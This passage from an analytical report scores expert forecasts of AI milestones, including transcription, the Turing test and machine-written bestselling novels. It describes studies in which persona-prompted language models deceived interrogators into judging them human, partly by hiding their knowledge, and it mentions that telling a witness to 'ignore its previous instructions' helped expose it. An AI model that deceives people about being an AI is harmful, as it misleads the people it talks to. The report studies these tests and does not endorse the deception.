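The earliest defensible date for transcription is November 2023, when OpenAI released the large version of Whisper that did so well compared with British listeners. October 2016 is too early because the question is mainly about handling accents and noise. The earliest defensible date for reading aloud is May 2022, with *NaturalSpeech*. The strict dates for both are still open, because transcription lacks a test with varied accents and reading aloud lacks one with expert listeners.

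Of the three milestones, telephone banking is the hardest to assign a date. There is good evidence for each of the four abilities separately, but none of the studies above was a fair test of the whole task. A fair test would randomly assign a bank's callers to people or to a machine, include the full range of requests, and count the solved problems and the annoyed customers. The most generous date is February 2024, based on Klarna's figures, but it requires accepting typed chat in place of telephone calls and the company's own claims in place of a trial. On a strict reading, the date is still open.

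The table shows how many years too late each forecast was, measured against the earliest date for each milestone. A minus sign means the forecast was too early.

| Milestone and earliest date | 2016 headline | 2016 raw median | 2019 raw median | 2022 raw median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone banking, February 2024 | 0.5 | −1.7 | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| Transcription, November 2023 | 0.4 | 2.6 | 0.9 | 3.7 |
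| Reading aloud, May 2022 | 3.1 | 4.1 | 0.4 | 5.2 |

The 2016 headline forecasts for telephone banking and transcription look very accurate here, but the accuracy of the telephone banking forecast depends on a milestone date that few sceptics would accept. If no machine could yet do the job in October 2026, that forecast was more than two years too early, and the raw median was more than four years too early. In that case, the 2019 and 2022 forecasts of 2027 could still be right.

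### Forecasts of the Turing test

The 32 milestones did not include passing for a person in conversation, which many readers would have expected to see first. In the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden witnesses, a person and a machine. Both try to persuade the interrogator that they are human, and the machine passes if the interrogator can't reliably tell which is which. Unlike a telephone banking system, the machine doesn't need a voice or access to anyone's account, but it does have to deceive the interrogator.

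Turing also made the first forecast. *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence* (2025) recounts that he expected a lay person, by the turn of the century, to have no more than a 70% chance of telling a machine from a person after five minutes. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) argues that the game was a device within Turing's larger argument about machine intelligence, and that practical contests only took hold in the early 1990s. If so, a forecast of when a machine will "pass" depends on which contest the forecaster has in mind, and forecasters had very different contests in mind.

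*How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) describes a survey of 21 people at a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the breadth of human ability. Participants estimated when a machine would converse "well enough to pass as a human". AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* lists the median dates as 2020 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%. When some participants asked which version of the Turing test was meant, the organisers steered them to a one-hour conversation, because a simple chatbot might get through five minutes. AI Impacts points out that people who attend such a conference are probably more optimistic than most about human-level AI.

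Several participants thought that a machine capable of Nobel-quality science might come before one that could pass the test. One said that to pass, a machine would have to "skillfully hide such mental superiorities", and another that it would have to fake human irrationality and emotion. Language models passed the test sixteen years later, much as these two participants had described.

The best-known bet dates from 2002. The inventor Ray Kurzweil wagered that a computer would pass by the end of 2029, and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that none would. Kapor's reason was that a computer lacks understanding of subtle human experience and emotion. The rules, which Kurzweil (2002) published in *A wager on the Turing test*, are far stricter than Turing's five minutes. Three judges each interview the computer and three people for two hours apiece, which comes to 24 hours of interviews.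 The computer has to meet two conditions:

- At least two of the three judges must decide that it is human.
- The judges also rank the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three people.

Forecasters on Metaculus, a website where people make and score predictions, have been estimating Kurzweil's chances since 2020. In October 2025, 525 forecasters gave a probability of 85% on Barnett's (2020) question, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*. A separate question covers a "long, informed, adversarial" test. Its median forecast slipped by about five months in 2025, from December 2028 in February to May 2029 in October, although researchers first reported a pass in the ordinary test that year. Either forecasters thought that result had little bearing on the harder version, or the shift is noise from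 the few dozen people who revise their answers.

Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with a strong record, defined AGI as a system that can pass a hard version of the Turing test. In *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*, Yagudin, Mann and Sempere (2023) specified an adversarial test against a person in the top 5% who can consult experts. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, the team gave a 63% chance of such a system by 2050 and an 81% chance by 2100.

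### From two parties to three

At a 2014 event, a chatbot called Eugene Goostman convinced 33% of the judges in five-minute chats that it was human, and the organisers declared that it had passed the Turing test. Kurzweil complained of an era of "premature announcements".

Better-controlled work came with language models. Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, ran a public online game in which each interrogator talked to one witness and judged whether it was human. With its best prompt (the written instructions it receives beforehand), GPT-4 passed in 49.7% of games. Real people passed in only 66%, ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, in 22%, and GPT-3.5 in 20%. Jones and Bergen adapted that prompt for *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024). The new version described the model as a paid worker on Prolific, a site that recruits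 people for studies, and included a name, a location and some recent news.

An interrogator who questions one witness at a time can only compare it with an idea of what people are like, and may call everyone human. In Turing's design, the interrogator questions a real person alongside the machine, which removes that problem. This format is also harder for the machine, and older language models had lost more than 90% of their games in it.

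Jones and Bergen used Turing's design in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), having released the first results in March 2025. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 workers on Prolific. Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as a human witness. The interrogator saw the two conversations side by side, sent the first message in each, and had up to five minutes to decide which witness was human. The median game had eight messages.

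The interrogators picked the machine as the human in the following share of games. Random guessing would give 50%.

| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific workers | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
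| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Interrogators took OpenAI's GPT-4.5, rather than the real person, to be the human nearly three times in four. They chose Meta's Llama, whose weights anyone can download, about as often as the real person.

The result for Llama is less secure than the one for GPT-4.5. Jones and Bergen's claim that Llama passed rests on the absence of a significant difference, which a small or careless study could also produce. They included ELIZA to check for this, and interrogators identified it well above chance. But Llama won 49 of its 108 games against undergraduates, and the standard margin of error puts its true win rate between about 36% and 55%. The undergraduates might therefore have been picking the right witness nearly two times in three. GPT-4.5's result doesn't have this problem, because its win rate was significantly above 50% in both groups.

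### The persona prompt

Most of the difference in the table comes from the two kinds of prompt. The prompt without a persona included the information that the model was taking part in a Turing test, an instruction to convince the interrogator it was human, and some useful facts about the game and recent news. The persona prompt added instructions to act as a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Those instructions raised GPT-4.5's score from 36% to 73%. Without them, it did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group.

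The researchers wrote the persona, so it is fair to ask whether they or the model passed the test. Jones and Bergen reply that every program needs instructions, that a developer could train the same behaviour into a model, and that a model with no prompt would fail trivially by revealing that it is an AI. They concede that the models could not work out for themselves how to seem human. Bergen told UC San Diego's news service that there is a gap between being able to appear human and being able to "figure out what it would take".

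For a forecast of what is feasible, their reply is enough, since a laboratory could write any prompt it liked. The persona is more of a problem for anyone who wanted the test to measure intelligence. Only 12% of the games included the questions about knowledge and reasoning that Turing imagined, while 61% included small talk. One of the reasons that best predicted a correct verdict was that a witness didn't know something any AI would know. The persona worked partly by making a very knowledgeable system look like a person who knew less, as the 2009 participant had expected.

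### Are five minutes and lay judges enough?

The most common objection to these results is that five minutes with an untrained judge is a weak test. Turing proposed the five minutes, and he said in 1952 that the jury "should not be expert about machines" (quoted in *Normality and the Turing Test*, 2025). The test is therefore faithful to his proposal, but that doesn't make it demanding. When the machine was ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, interrogators on Prolific identified the human 73% of the time, only three points above the 70% in Turing's forecast. Some of them chose ELIZA because it was rude or sarcastic, which they did not expect of an AI.

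Jones and Bergen answered the complaint about time by running the test again with 15 minutes and no option to finish early. The 205 participants, all from Prolific, exchanged a median of 22 messages per conversation. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona.

| Machine | Share of games won in 15 minutes |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 with persona | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 56% |
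| ELIZA | 17% |

Both language models passed again. Only Llama used the same persona at both lengths, and its win rate among Prolific workers fell from 65% to 56%. With about 150 games at each length, that drop could easily be chance. It could also mean that longer conversations help interrogators a little, in which case an hour might help them more. In the five-minute games, interrogators who took longer did better against Llama, which fits the second explanation.

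The evidence against the complaint about lay judges is weaker. In the three-party tests, interrogators who knew more about language models or used chatbots more often were no more accurate. But in the 2023 game, knowledge of language models and practice at the game were both associated with better detection. Unusual tactics, such as typing nonsense or telling the witness to ignore its previous instructions, worked in the three-party tests, but few interrogators tried them. A judge who had studied these systems would probably use them every time. Jones and Bergen did not recruit experts, pay for correct verdicts or let people practise with feedback, and they suggest all three for future work, along with tests of an hour or more.

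The Kurzweil–Kapor rules would meet most of these objections, but with only three judges, the result would depend partly on luck. If a computer were a perfect imitation and each judge independently called it human with probability *h*, it would convince at least two of the three with probability *h*²(3 − 2*h*). With *h* at 66%, the rate for real people in the 2023 game, that is about 73%. The computer would also have to meet the ranking condition, so even a perfect imitation could easily fail a single trial. The rules require at least three trials in a session, and they let Kurzweil call for a session before 2029 if he finds the money.

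### Dating the Turing test

This report dates a milestone by when the system was released, not when it was studied, so a machine could pass Turing's five-minute test with lay judges by July 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1 405B. A reader who distrusts the Llama result would choose February 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-4.5. The choice makes little difference to how accurate any of the forecasts looks.

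| Forecast | Test the forecaster had in mind | Date given |
|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | Five minutes, lay interrogator right at most 70% of the time | About 2000 |
| AGI-09 participants, 2009 | Conversation, with some participants steered to one hour | 2040 (even odds) |
| Kurzweil, 2002 | Two hours with each of three judges | By the end of 2029 |
| Metaculus, October 2025 | Long, informed and adversarial | May 2029 (even odds) |

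Turing's forecast was about 24 years too early. The 2009 participants' forecast was about 15 years too late, if the five-minute test is the right standard. If they meant an hour-long test, the five-minute and fifteen-minute games can't show whether they were right. Those games can't settle Kurzweil's bet or the Metaculus question either.

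## Writing a bestselling novel

In 2016, respondents expected a machine to write a good school history essay about 23 years before it could write a novel or short story good enough to reach the *New York Times* bestseller list. Only two of the 32 milestones had later headline dates, both in mathematics. The forecast date for the bestseller has since moved more than that of any other language milestone.

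### From 2049 to the early 2030s

Surveys after 2016 gave much earlier dates.

| Survey | Figure | Date for even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Headline | 2049 |
| 2016 | Raw median | 2046 |
| 2019 | Raw median, for a book that has to reach the list | 2034 |
| 2022 | Raw median | 2032 |
| 2023 | Headline | October 2033 at the latest |

The 2022 figure comes from Alexander. For 2023, TIME's *Katja Grace*, a profile of the survey's lead author, lists writing bestselling fiction among the tasks that AI had better than even odds of doing within ten years. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* gives the date as "before 2030", which is more specific than TIME's wording but consistent with it. DailyAI reproduced a post in which AI Impacts said that the expected time to a bestseller had dropped by about nine years since the 2022 survey.

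Grace and colleagues also tested the change between 2022 and 2023 among people who answered in years, comparing averages after discarding the most extreme answers. The expected wait for a bestseller was about six years shorter in 2023 (confidence interval 2.4 to 9.7 years), the largest change for any of the 32 tasks. Seven tasks passed the usual 5% significance test, where one or two would by chance, and all seven had moved earlier. The 2023 survey added authors from new conferences, but they don't explain the change, because their date for the bestseller differed from that of the NeurIPS and ICML authors by only 0.4 years.

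In 2016, the headline forecast for AI to assemble any LEGO set from its instructions was 8.4 years, a quarter of the forecast for writing a bestseller. By 2023, respondents expected AI to write a bestseller before it could assemble any LEGO set.

The fourth survey took place in December 2024. The forecast date for HLMI, the broadest milestone, became earlier again, moving from 2047 to 2042, according to the Hungarian news article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026). The organisers think the sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to. That matters for a question about what the best-resourced laboratories could do.

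### What the list measures

The *New York Times* ranks books by weekly sales, using figures that retailers report in confidence. Sales depend on the text, but also on the publisher's campaign, the season and the author's name. In 2013, a crime novel published as the work of an unknown writer, Robert Galbraith, had sold about 1,500 hardback copies in Britain when a newspaper revealed that J. K. Rowling had written it. Within days it topped Amazon's sales chart.

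A machine-written novel could therefore reach the bestseller list because a celebrity put their name to it, while a better one under an invented name could sell only a few hundred copies. Readers who knew a machine had written a book might buy it out of curiosity, or they might avoid it, as most customers avoided the sales bot that disclosed it was a machine.

The ESPAI wording avoids some of this. The text only has to be "good enough" for the list, and because the milestone is about feasibility, nobody has to publish or buy the novel. Alexander's short label, "Write a novel that becomes an NYT best-seller", makes the milestone depend on sales, which is closer to the question in the 2019 survey.

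"Good enough" is still vague, because the bestseller list has no quality threshold. It includes both formulaic thrillers and prize-winning literary fiction, and many equally good novels never reach it. The most sensible reading is that the machine's book would be about as likely to make the list as a typical listed book, given the same marketing campaign and the same name on the cover.

The wording also doesn't specify how much a person may help. In 2023 the Canadian writer Stephen Marche published a murder mystery, *Death of an Author*, and said that AI programs had written about 95% of its words under his detailed direction. A critic could credit the book to Marche because he decided what the programs should write, and a strict judge would want the machine to provide the plot as well as the sentences.

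### Experts and ordinary readers compare excerpts

The best evidence on the quality of machine-written prose comes from a contest between language models and writers who had, or were studying for, a master of fine arts (MFA) degree, the usual American postgraduate qualification in creative writing. The models and writers wrote excerpts of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 award-winning authors, and judges compared the excerpts in pairs without knowing who had written them. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) and *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) both describe this design, so their findings about expert judges are probably one result.

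In the first condition, the models had only a prompt with instructions and examples. Expert judges preferred the human writing in 83% of 150 comparisons. In the second, the researchers fine-tuned a model (trained it further) on an author's complete works. Experts then preferred the model's writing in 62% of 90 comparisons. With a sample of that size, the true rate could be from about 52% to 72%.

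*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* suggests that fine-tuning removed the clichés, awkward phrases and overly ornate language that experts had used to recognise AI writing. Results from two AI detectors fit this explanation. Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts and 3% of the fine-tuned ones, while GPTZero flagged 91% and 0%. Neither flagged any human-written excerpts.

General readers matter more than experts for a bestseller. They liked the prompted excerpts more than the experts did, so fine-tuning changed their preferences less. The two papers differ on whether a gap between the groups remained after fine-tuning. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* found no significant difference when it counted the majority verdict on each pair. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* found that general readers still favoured the AI excerpts by a wider margin than MFA-trained readers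 did. The papers may disagree because majority verdicts leave out the margin of each vote. Neither paper found that general readers preferred the human excerpts.

These results are strong evidence about prose but weak evidence about novels. An 80,000-word novel is almost 180 times as long as the longest excerpt. The human writers were imitating someone else's style, which is probably not what they do best, and none of them had to beat a bestselling author. The authors they imitated had won literary awards, but suspense and familiar series help a book reach the bestseller list at least as much as literary merit does. Choosing between two short passages is also quite different from choosing a book to buy, or deciding whether to finish it and recommend it.

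Fine-tuning a model on all of an author's published books also raises a copyright problem. This could stop a publisher from selling the result, though it doesn't affect what is technically feasible.

### Keeping a plot together

A novel has to stay consistent over hundreds of pages. A character who loses an arm in chapter three can't have both arms in chapter twenty, and the ending has to follow from events much earlier in the book. A model that simply keeps writing tends to drift, because it chooses each word to suit the text so far and nothing makes it work towards a planned ending.

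One remedy is to divide the work into stages. Yang, Tian and colleagues (2022) built a system called Re3 that first wrote a plan with a setting, characters and an outline. It then drafted the story a passage at a time, with the plan and a summary of earlier events in the prompt. It also ranked alternative passages and corrected factual contradictions. Readers judged the overall plot coherent in 14 percentage points more of Re3's stories than of those by a similar model that only continued the text. The stories were a little over 2,000 words long, about a fortieth the length of a novel.

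A model also has to keep track of a long book. In *One Thousand and One Pairs*, Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024) gave models whole novels, most of them recent, and pairs of nearly identical claims about each, one true and one false. GPT-4o did best, judging both claims correctly in 56% of pairs, compared with 25% for guessing. Writing may be easier than this test in one respect, since a system can keep notes on its own plot. The 56% also reflects only the models of 2024, and those of late 2026 are far stronger than GPT-4o.

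Another weakness is that the stories resemble one another. In *Echoes in AI*, Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 and Llama 3 write many versions of a story from the same prompt. The same plot elements recurred, even across the two models, while the plots of the original human stories rarely reappeared. An editor might find one of these stories inventive and notice the repetition only after reading several.

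The similarity of machine-written plots is a smaller obstacle to this milestone than it first seems. The machine needs to write only one good book, and a laboratory could generate thousands of plots and keep the most unusual. Bestselling genres also reuse plots heavily. Similarity would matter more for a claim that machines could regularly write bestsellers, because readers would tire of the repetition.

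### What would settle it

Both the first defensible date and the strict date for this milestone are still open. The task mainly requires a complete story that holds a large readership, but the blind comparisons covered only passages of a page or two. Someone who thought good prose was the main obstacle could argue for October 2025, when *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* appeared. That date would make the 2016 headline forecast almost 24 years too late and the 2022 raw median nearly seven years too late. This argument depends on assuming that a model able to write a good page can also write a good book, which is the most doubtful part of the claim.

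Alexander listed the milestone as unmet in June 2023, but that is weak evidence about the models of 2026. The bestseller list is also a poor guide to their ability. A publisher could release a machine-written novel without saying so, and the detector results suggest that outsiders might not be able to tell from the text. A novel known to be machine-written might sell as a curiosity. Under the 2019 wording, a place on the list would be enough, provided the public could verify how the book was produced.

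Testing machine-written novels in shops would take many books. Suppose one in twenty new novels with a full marketing campaign reaches the bestseller list. If a publisher gave twenty machine-written novels that campaign, and they were exactly as good as the others, there would still be a 36% chance that none reached the list. The publisher would need about 59 books to bring that chance below 5%.

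Blind reading of whole books would be cheaper. Researchers could mix machine-written novels with advance copies of forthcoming human ones, remove the authors' names, and record which books readers finished, how they rated them and whether they would buy another. Some of the human novels would later reach the bestseller list, and researchers could compare the machine's novels with those. If readers liked both about equally, a fair-minded sceptic should accept that the milestone has been met. Existing bestsellers would be less suitable, because readers might recognise them and models may have trained on them.

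### A forecast that moved with nothing to check it

Forecasts for most of the 2016 milestones moved later between the first two ESPAI surveys, by a median of three years according to Alexander. But the raw median forecast for writing a bestseller moved 14 years earlier, and forecasts for the two distant mathematics milestones moved earlier by even more.

Most of the shift in the forecast had already happened by 2019, when the raw median was 2034 for a harder version of the task. The 2019 respondents had seen GPT-2 but not GPT-3. ChatGPT can't have caused the shift, because it came out after the 2022 survey closed.

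Some of the change may also be sampling error in the 2016 figure, since the raw median of 2046 comes from 15 people. If they were a random sample, the range from the fourth-lowest answer to the fourth-highest would contain the whole field's median about 96% of the time. That range is close to the published interquartile range of 12.5 to 50 years, or roughly 2029 to 2066. It includes 2032, the forecast from the 2022 survey, so the field's median in 2016 could already have been much earlier than 2046. The later surveys' results are close enough to one another to suggest that 2046 was the outlier.

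The time since the surveys gives little evidence about which date was better. A forecaster who in 2016 gave even odds by 2049 would have put the chance of success by October 2026 at about 20%, assuming the milestone was equally likely to arrive in any given year if it had not arrived already. On the same assumption, a forecaster who in 2022 gave even odds by 2032 would have put it at about 26%. If the milestone is still unmet, that is hardly any evidence for one date over the other, because the two forecasters would have given that outcome probabilities of about 80% and 74%. If a machine could already write such a book, both dates were too late, and 2049 by much more.

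## All the forecasts scored together

Two people graded the 2016 survey's full list of milestone forecasts in 2023. Levermore used the Brier score in March, and Alexander compared forecast dates with outcomes in June for both the 2016 and 2022 surveys. Both thought the 2016 respondents had done well, but their results depend heavily on a few disputed verdicts, most of them about language.

### Levermore's score for 2016

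Levermore checked which of the 32 milestones an AI system had publicly reached by February 2023, about six and a half years after the survey. He compared these outcomes with the chances respondents had given for 5.5 years, based on the raw medians, because the survey's definition of "feasible" allows a laboratory one year. He left out the people who had answered in probabilities, because their shortest period was ten years and had more than three years left.

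Levermore judged that 10 of the 32 milestones had happened, with a 90% range of 7 to 15 because some verdicts were doubtful. The respondents' answers implied about 9. A forecaster can get the total right but be wrong about which milestones happened, so Levermore also calculated a Brier score. This is the average, over all 32 milestones, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the milestone happened, 0 if it did not).

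Respondents had given years for only three probabilities, so he needed a rule for estimating the chance at 5.5 years. He used the highest of the three probabilities whose date had passed by then, or 10% if none had.

| Milestone | Years to 10%, 50%, 90% | Chance assigned | Levermore's verdict | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factoid questions | 3, 5, 10 | 50% | Met | (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25 |
| Open-ended questions | 5, 10, 15 | 10% | Met | (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 |
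| History essay | 2, 7, 15 | 10% | Not met | (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 |

Under this rule, 24 milestones get a 10% chance, seven get 50%, and the World Series of Poker gets 90%. Six of the 24 happened, and each adds 0.81 to the total. The other 18 add 0.01 each, the seven at 50% add 0.25 each whether or not they happened, and poker adds 0.01. The sum is 6.80, and dividing by 32 gives Levermore's published score of 0.21.

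Rounding down worsens the experts' score on tasks that happened and improves it on tasks that did not. At 5.5 years, for example, a straight line between the respondents' dates gives an 80% chance that a machine could beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds, while rounding down gives 50%. Levermore thought that rounding down penalised the experts unfairly, but it hardly matters overall, since using straight lines for every milestone gives a score of 0.22.

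### How good is 0.21?

A score of 0.21 is slightly better than the 0.25 from answering 50% to every question. Levermore also tested whether the experts had been too hopeful or too cautious overall, by multiplying or dividing all their forecast times by the same factor. Multiplying by 1.5 worsened the score to 0.26 (the body of his article says 0.27), and dividing by 1.5 worsened it to 0.29. Using a factor of 1.2 gave 0.25 and 0.24.

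Applying the same rule to the published medians gives narrower gaps in the same direction, with scores of 0.24 for dates 1.5 times later and 0.25 for dates 1.5 times sooner. As of February 2023, no general correction for optimism or pessimism would have improved the 2016 forecasts.

It is less certain that the experts knew which tasks would come first. Levermore shuffled the forecasts among the milestones at random and got 0.31, which he took as slight evidence that the experts had a sense of the order. But he shuffled them only once, and the average over all possible shuffles is 0.27. The experts' actual forecasts still scored better than that. However, a forecaster who gave every task the same 28% chance (9 in 32) would have scored 0.22, so the experts' judgements about particular tasks added almost nothing to their good guess at the total.

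### What one verdict is worth

If Levermore had marked the history essay as met, its score would have risen from 0.01 to 0.81. The extra 0.80, divided by 32, would have added 0.025 to the experts' average, raising it from 0.21 to 0.24, close to the score for answering 50% every time.

The penalty would have been odd, because the essay forecast was one of the best in the survey. Respondents gave even odds by mid-2023, and ChatGPT came out about half a year before that. Levermore's rule counts the forecast as 10% because the comparison date was a year and a half before the 50% date. If the chance rose in a straight line between the 10% and 50% dates, the forecast would be 38% and the penalty 0.38.

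Two scores are in circulation. Levermore's *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (2023) first gave a score of 0.19. Within days he changed two verdicts. He now judged that AI had not beaten the best StarCraft players and that it could explain a computer's moves in a game. The StarCraft change made no difference because the forecast was 50%, which scores 0.25 whether or not the milestone was met. The other change added 0.025 to the score.

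The language milestones are the most exposed to this kind of revision. There are eleven of them, counting the one about learning a language from subtitled films, and on Levermore's own verdicts they average 0.25, against 0.19 for the other 21. Replacing his verdicts with the dates from the preceding sections gives very different results:

- On the earliest defensible dates, machines had by February 2023 managed the essay, amateur-level translation, reading aloud, open-ended questions and questions with no definite answer. The experts' average for the eleven language tasks is then 0.40.
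- On the strict dates, machines had managed none of the eleven, and the average is 0.03.

With Levermore's verdicts on everything else, the full list would score 0.26 in the first case and 0.14 in the second. That difference is larger than the one between the scores of the real forecasts and any of his stretched or shrunken versions, so the Brier score isn't much use for judging the experts until people agree on what counts as reaching a milestone.

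### Alexander's two reports

Alexander used the same raw medians but graded them by date, with a panel of judges for the harder cases. He reported that the 2016 respondents had forecast six milestones too early and six too late. Levermore penalized the experts 0.81 each for the same six late forecasts. Alexander's table shows seven forecasts that were too early, or eight counting one that missed by half a year, so the balance he describes is roughly right.

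He also says that the experts' "90% confidence interval" failed only once, for Angry Birds. But the span between the 10% and 90% dates is an 80% interval, because a well-calibrated forecaster should see one milestone in ten arrive before the 10% date and one in ten after the 90% date. About six of the 32 milestones should eventually fall outside it.

A single miss by June 2023 is also less impressive than it sounds, because few milestones could have been late by then. The 90% date had passed for only three milestones, which were poker, Angry Birds, and sorting images of unfamiliar objects into classes. By the summer of 2026 it had passed for nine. The other six included telephone banking and factoid questions, which still lack a strict date, and three tasks that Alexander listed as unmet in 2023 (StarCraft, laundry, and learning Atari games in twenty minutes). If the forecasts were well calibrated,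 only about one of the nine should have missed its 90% date, and Angry Birds already had. Even using the lenient dates for the two language tasks, the experts would have been overconfident about tasks they thought were close, unless machines have managed most of the other three since 2023.

Alexander counted nine milestones from the 2022 survey that arrived earlier than forecast and none that arrived on time or late. He was grading in June 2023, and the earliest date forecast in the survey was 2024, so no milestone could yet have counted as on time or late.

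According to Alexander, eight of the nine milestones that had been met were met before the date by which respondents had given them a 10% chance. If respondents had judged the chances well, only about three of the 32 milestones should ever have been met that early, but eight were within a year. Alexander's tables also treat two tasks inconsistently. When he grades the 2016 survey, he dates transcription to 2022 and making a new video of a scene from another angle to 2021, but he lists both as unmet when he grades the 2022 survey. Counting them would bring the number met to eleven.

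Three of the nine had happened before anyone answered the survey, and the other six came with ChatGPT or GPT-4. The nine are therefore not separate surprises, since a single advance in language models accounts for two-thirds of them.

### Forecasting things that had already happened

In 2019 the program Pluribus beat professional poker players, including a World Series of Poker champion, and all three of Alexander's judges agreed that this met the poker milestone. The 2022 respondents expected that milestone to be met in 2027. Alexander dates two other milestones, sorting images into new classes and writing simple Python code, to 2021, and the respondents expected both in 2025.

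The survey asked how many years it would be until each task was feasible, so the right answer for a task already done was zero, which Alexander says a few people gave. Before publishing the data, the organisers removed logically impossible answers, such as chances that fall as the years go by, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). Answering "five years" for a task already done is wrong but not logically impossible, so those answers stayed in.

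Respondents may have assumed that a survey wouldn't ask about a finished task, and so interpreted the task as something harder. Alexander tested this with the five milestones that his judges credited to ChatGPT, none of which had been reached when the survey closed. Respondents predicted that these would take between four and ten years, but they took about four months. The forecasts for unfinished tasks were as bad as those for finished ones, so confusion over the question can't explain most of the error.

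The problem was more widespread than Alexander found if each milestone is given its earliest defensible date. By the summer of 2022, machines had arguably reached four of the language milestones in this survey: translating as well as an amateur in 2018, answering the two harder kinds of question in December 2021, and reading aloud in May 2022.

Alexander also compared the order in which respondents expected AI to master the tasks with the order in which it did. For the 2022 answers, the correlation was between 0.1 and 0.2, where 1 would mean a perfect match and 0 no relation. One reason it was so low is that many tasks had the same median forecast. Sixteen of the 32 medians in his table are exactly 2027, five years after the survey. In the 2016 survey, fifteen of the 32 medians were exactly ten years.

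### Games and robots

Some forecasts for milestones outside language were too early and others too late. In this table, the 2016 headline dates come from Grace and colleagues, the 2016 raw medians from Levermore, and the last two columns from Alexander.

| Milestone | 2016 headline | 2016 raw median | 2022 raw median | Alexander's date (June 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry Birds, better than the best players | 2019 | 2020 | 2024 | Unmet |
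| World Series of Poker | 2020 | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Folding laundry like a shop employee | 2022 | 2021 | 2027 | Unmet |
| StarCraft 2, better than the best players | 2022 | 2021 | 2025 | Unmet |
| Half of Atari games after 20 minutes' play | 2023 | 2021 | 2027 | Unmet |
| Simple Python code | 2024 | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Assembling any LEGO set | 2024 | 2026 | 2027 | Unmet |
| All Atari games, better than testers | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | Unmet |
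| Beating the fastest runners over 5 km | 2028 | 2026 | 2032 | Unmet |
| Go, with no more practice than a person | 2034 | 2024 | 2032 | Unmet |
| Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | 2051 | 2027 | Unmet |
| Publishable mathematical research | 2059 | 2066 | 2037 | Unmet |

Levermore concluded that AI had advanced faster than the experts expected in writing and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics. Several of the late game milestones limit how much the machine may practice, in one case to twenty minutes, which makes them much harder than matching a person eventually. Grace and colleagues told respondents that AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games against itself, while the champion it faced, Lee Sedol, had played about 50,000 in his life. They also noted that the first well-known Atari program needed hundreds of hours of play to beat professional testers on 47% of games.

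Later work came closer to the Atari target than a grade of "unmet" implies. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) described a program that beat the standard human score on the median game after two hours of play, six times as long as the milestone allows. Another milestone covers all Atari games and sets no limit on practice. In 2020 Badia, Piot and colleagues at DeepMind presented *Agent57*, which beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 games that researchers normally use. A strict grader can still call this milestone unmet because Atari's consoles had hundreds of games, but a lenient one would date it to 2020. The 2016 headline forecast would then be about five years too late, and the 2022 questionnaire would include one more task that was already finished.

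Angry Birds is weaker evidence of the experts' optimism than it seems, because the largest laboratories had little reason to enter the competition for programs that play it. Levermore counted only public successes, so he will have missed the most successes on tasks that no well-funded group wants to attempt, and some of the experts' worst forecasts were for those tasks.

The robotics assessments in the table date from 2023. Robots have improved quickly since then, so laundry, LEGO and running need new tests before anyone counts them as failures in 2026. Whether the forecast date for running has passed also depends on which forecast is used, since the raw median fell in the summer of 2026 and the headline date is in 2028.

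### Code and mathematics

Both graders accepted that AI could write simple Python programs, and Alexander dated this to 2021, three years before the 2016 survey's headline forecast and five before its raw median. The wording leaves some room for objection. The task is to write code for a method such as quicksort, a standard way of sorting a list, when the system is "given only" a definition of a sorted list and some worked examples. A language model trained on public code has already seen many copies of quicksort. The milestone is met if "given" refers only to what the system receives with the request. If it also covers training data, no general language model could ever meet the milestone, because all of them learn from public text. The first reading is more sensible, because the survey's other milestones are explicit when they restrict training, as in the Go task.

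The largest errors in the 2016 forecasts were in mathematics. Respondents gave AI a 10% chance by 2031, and even odds by 2051, of matching the best human entrants in the Putnam, a competition for North American undergraduates. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper, where the best student had scored 90. DeepSeek marked the answers itself and the problems had been public for almost a year, so some caution is reasonable. If the result stands, the 2016 headline forecast was about 24 years too late, and even the 10% date was more than five years too late.

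The 2022 respondents did far better on the Putnam, although the second survey was generally less accurate than the first. Their median forecast was 2027, less than two years after DeepSeek's result.

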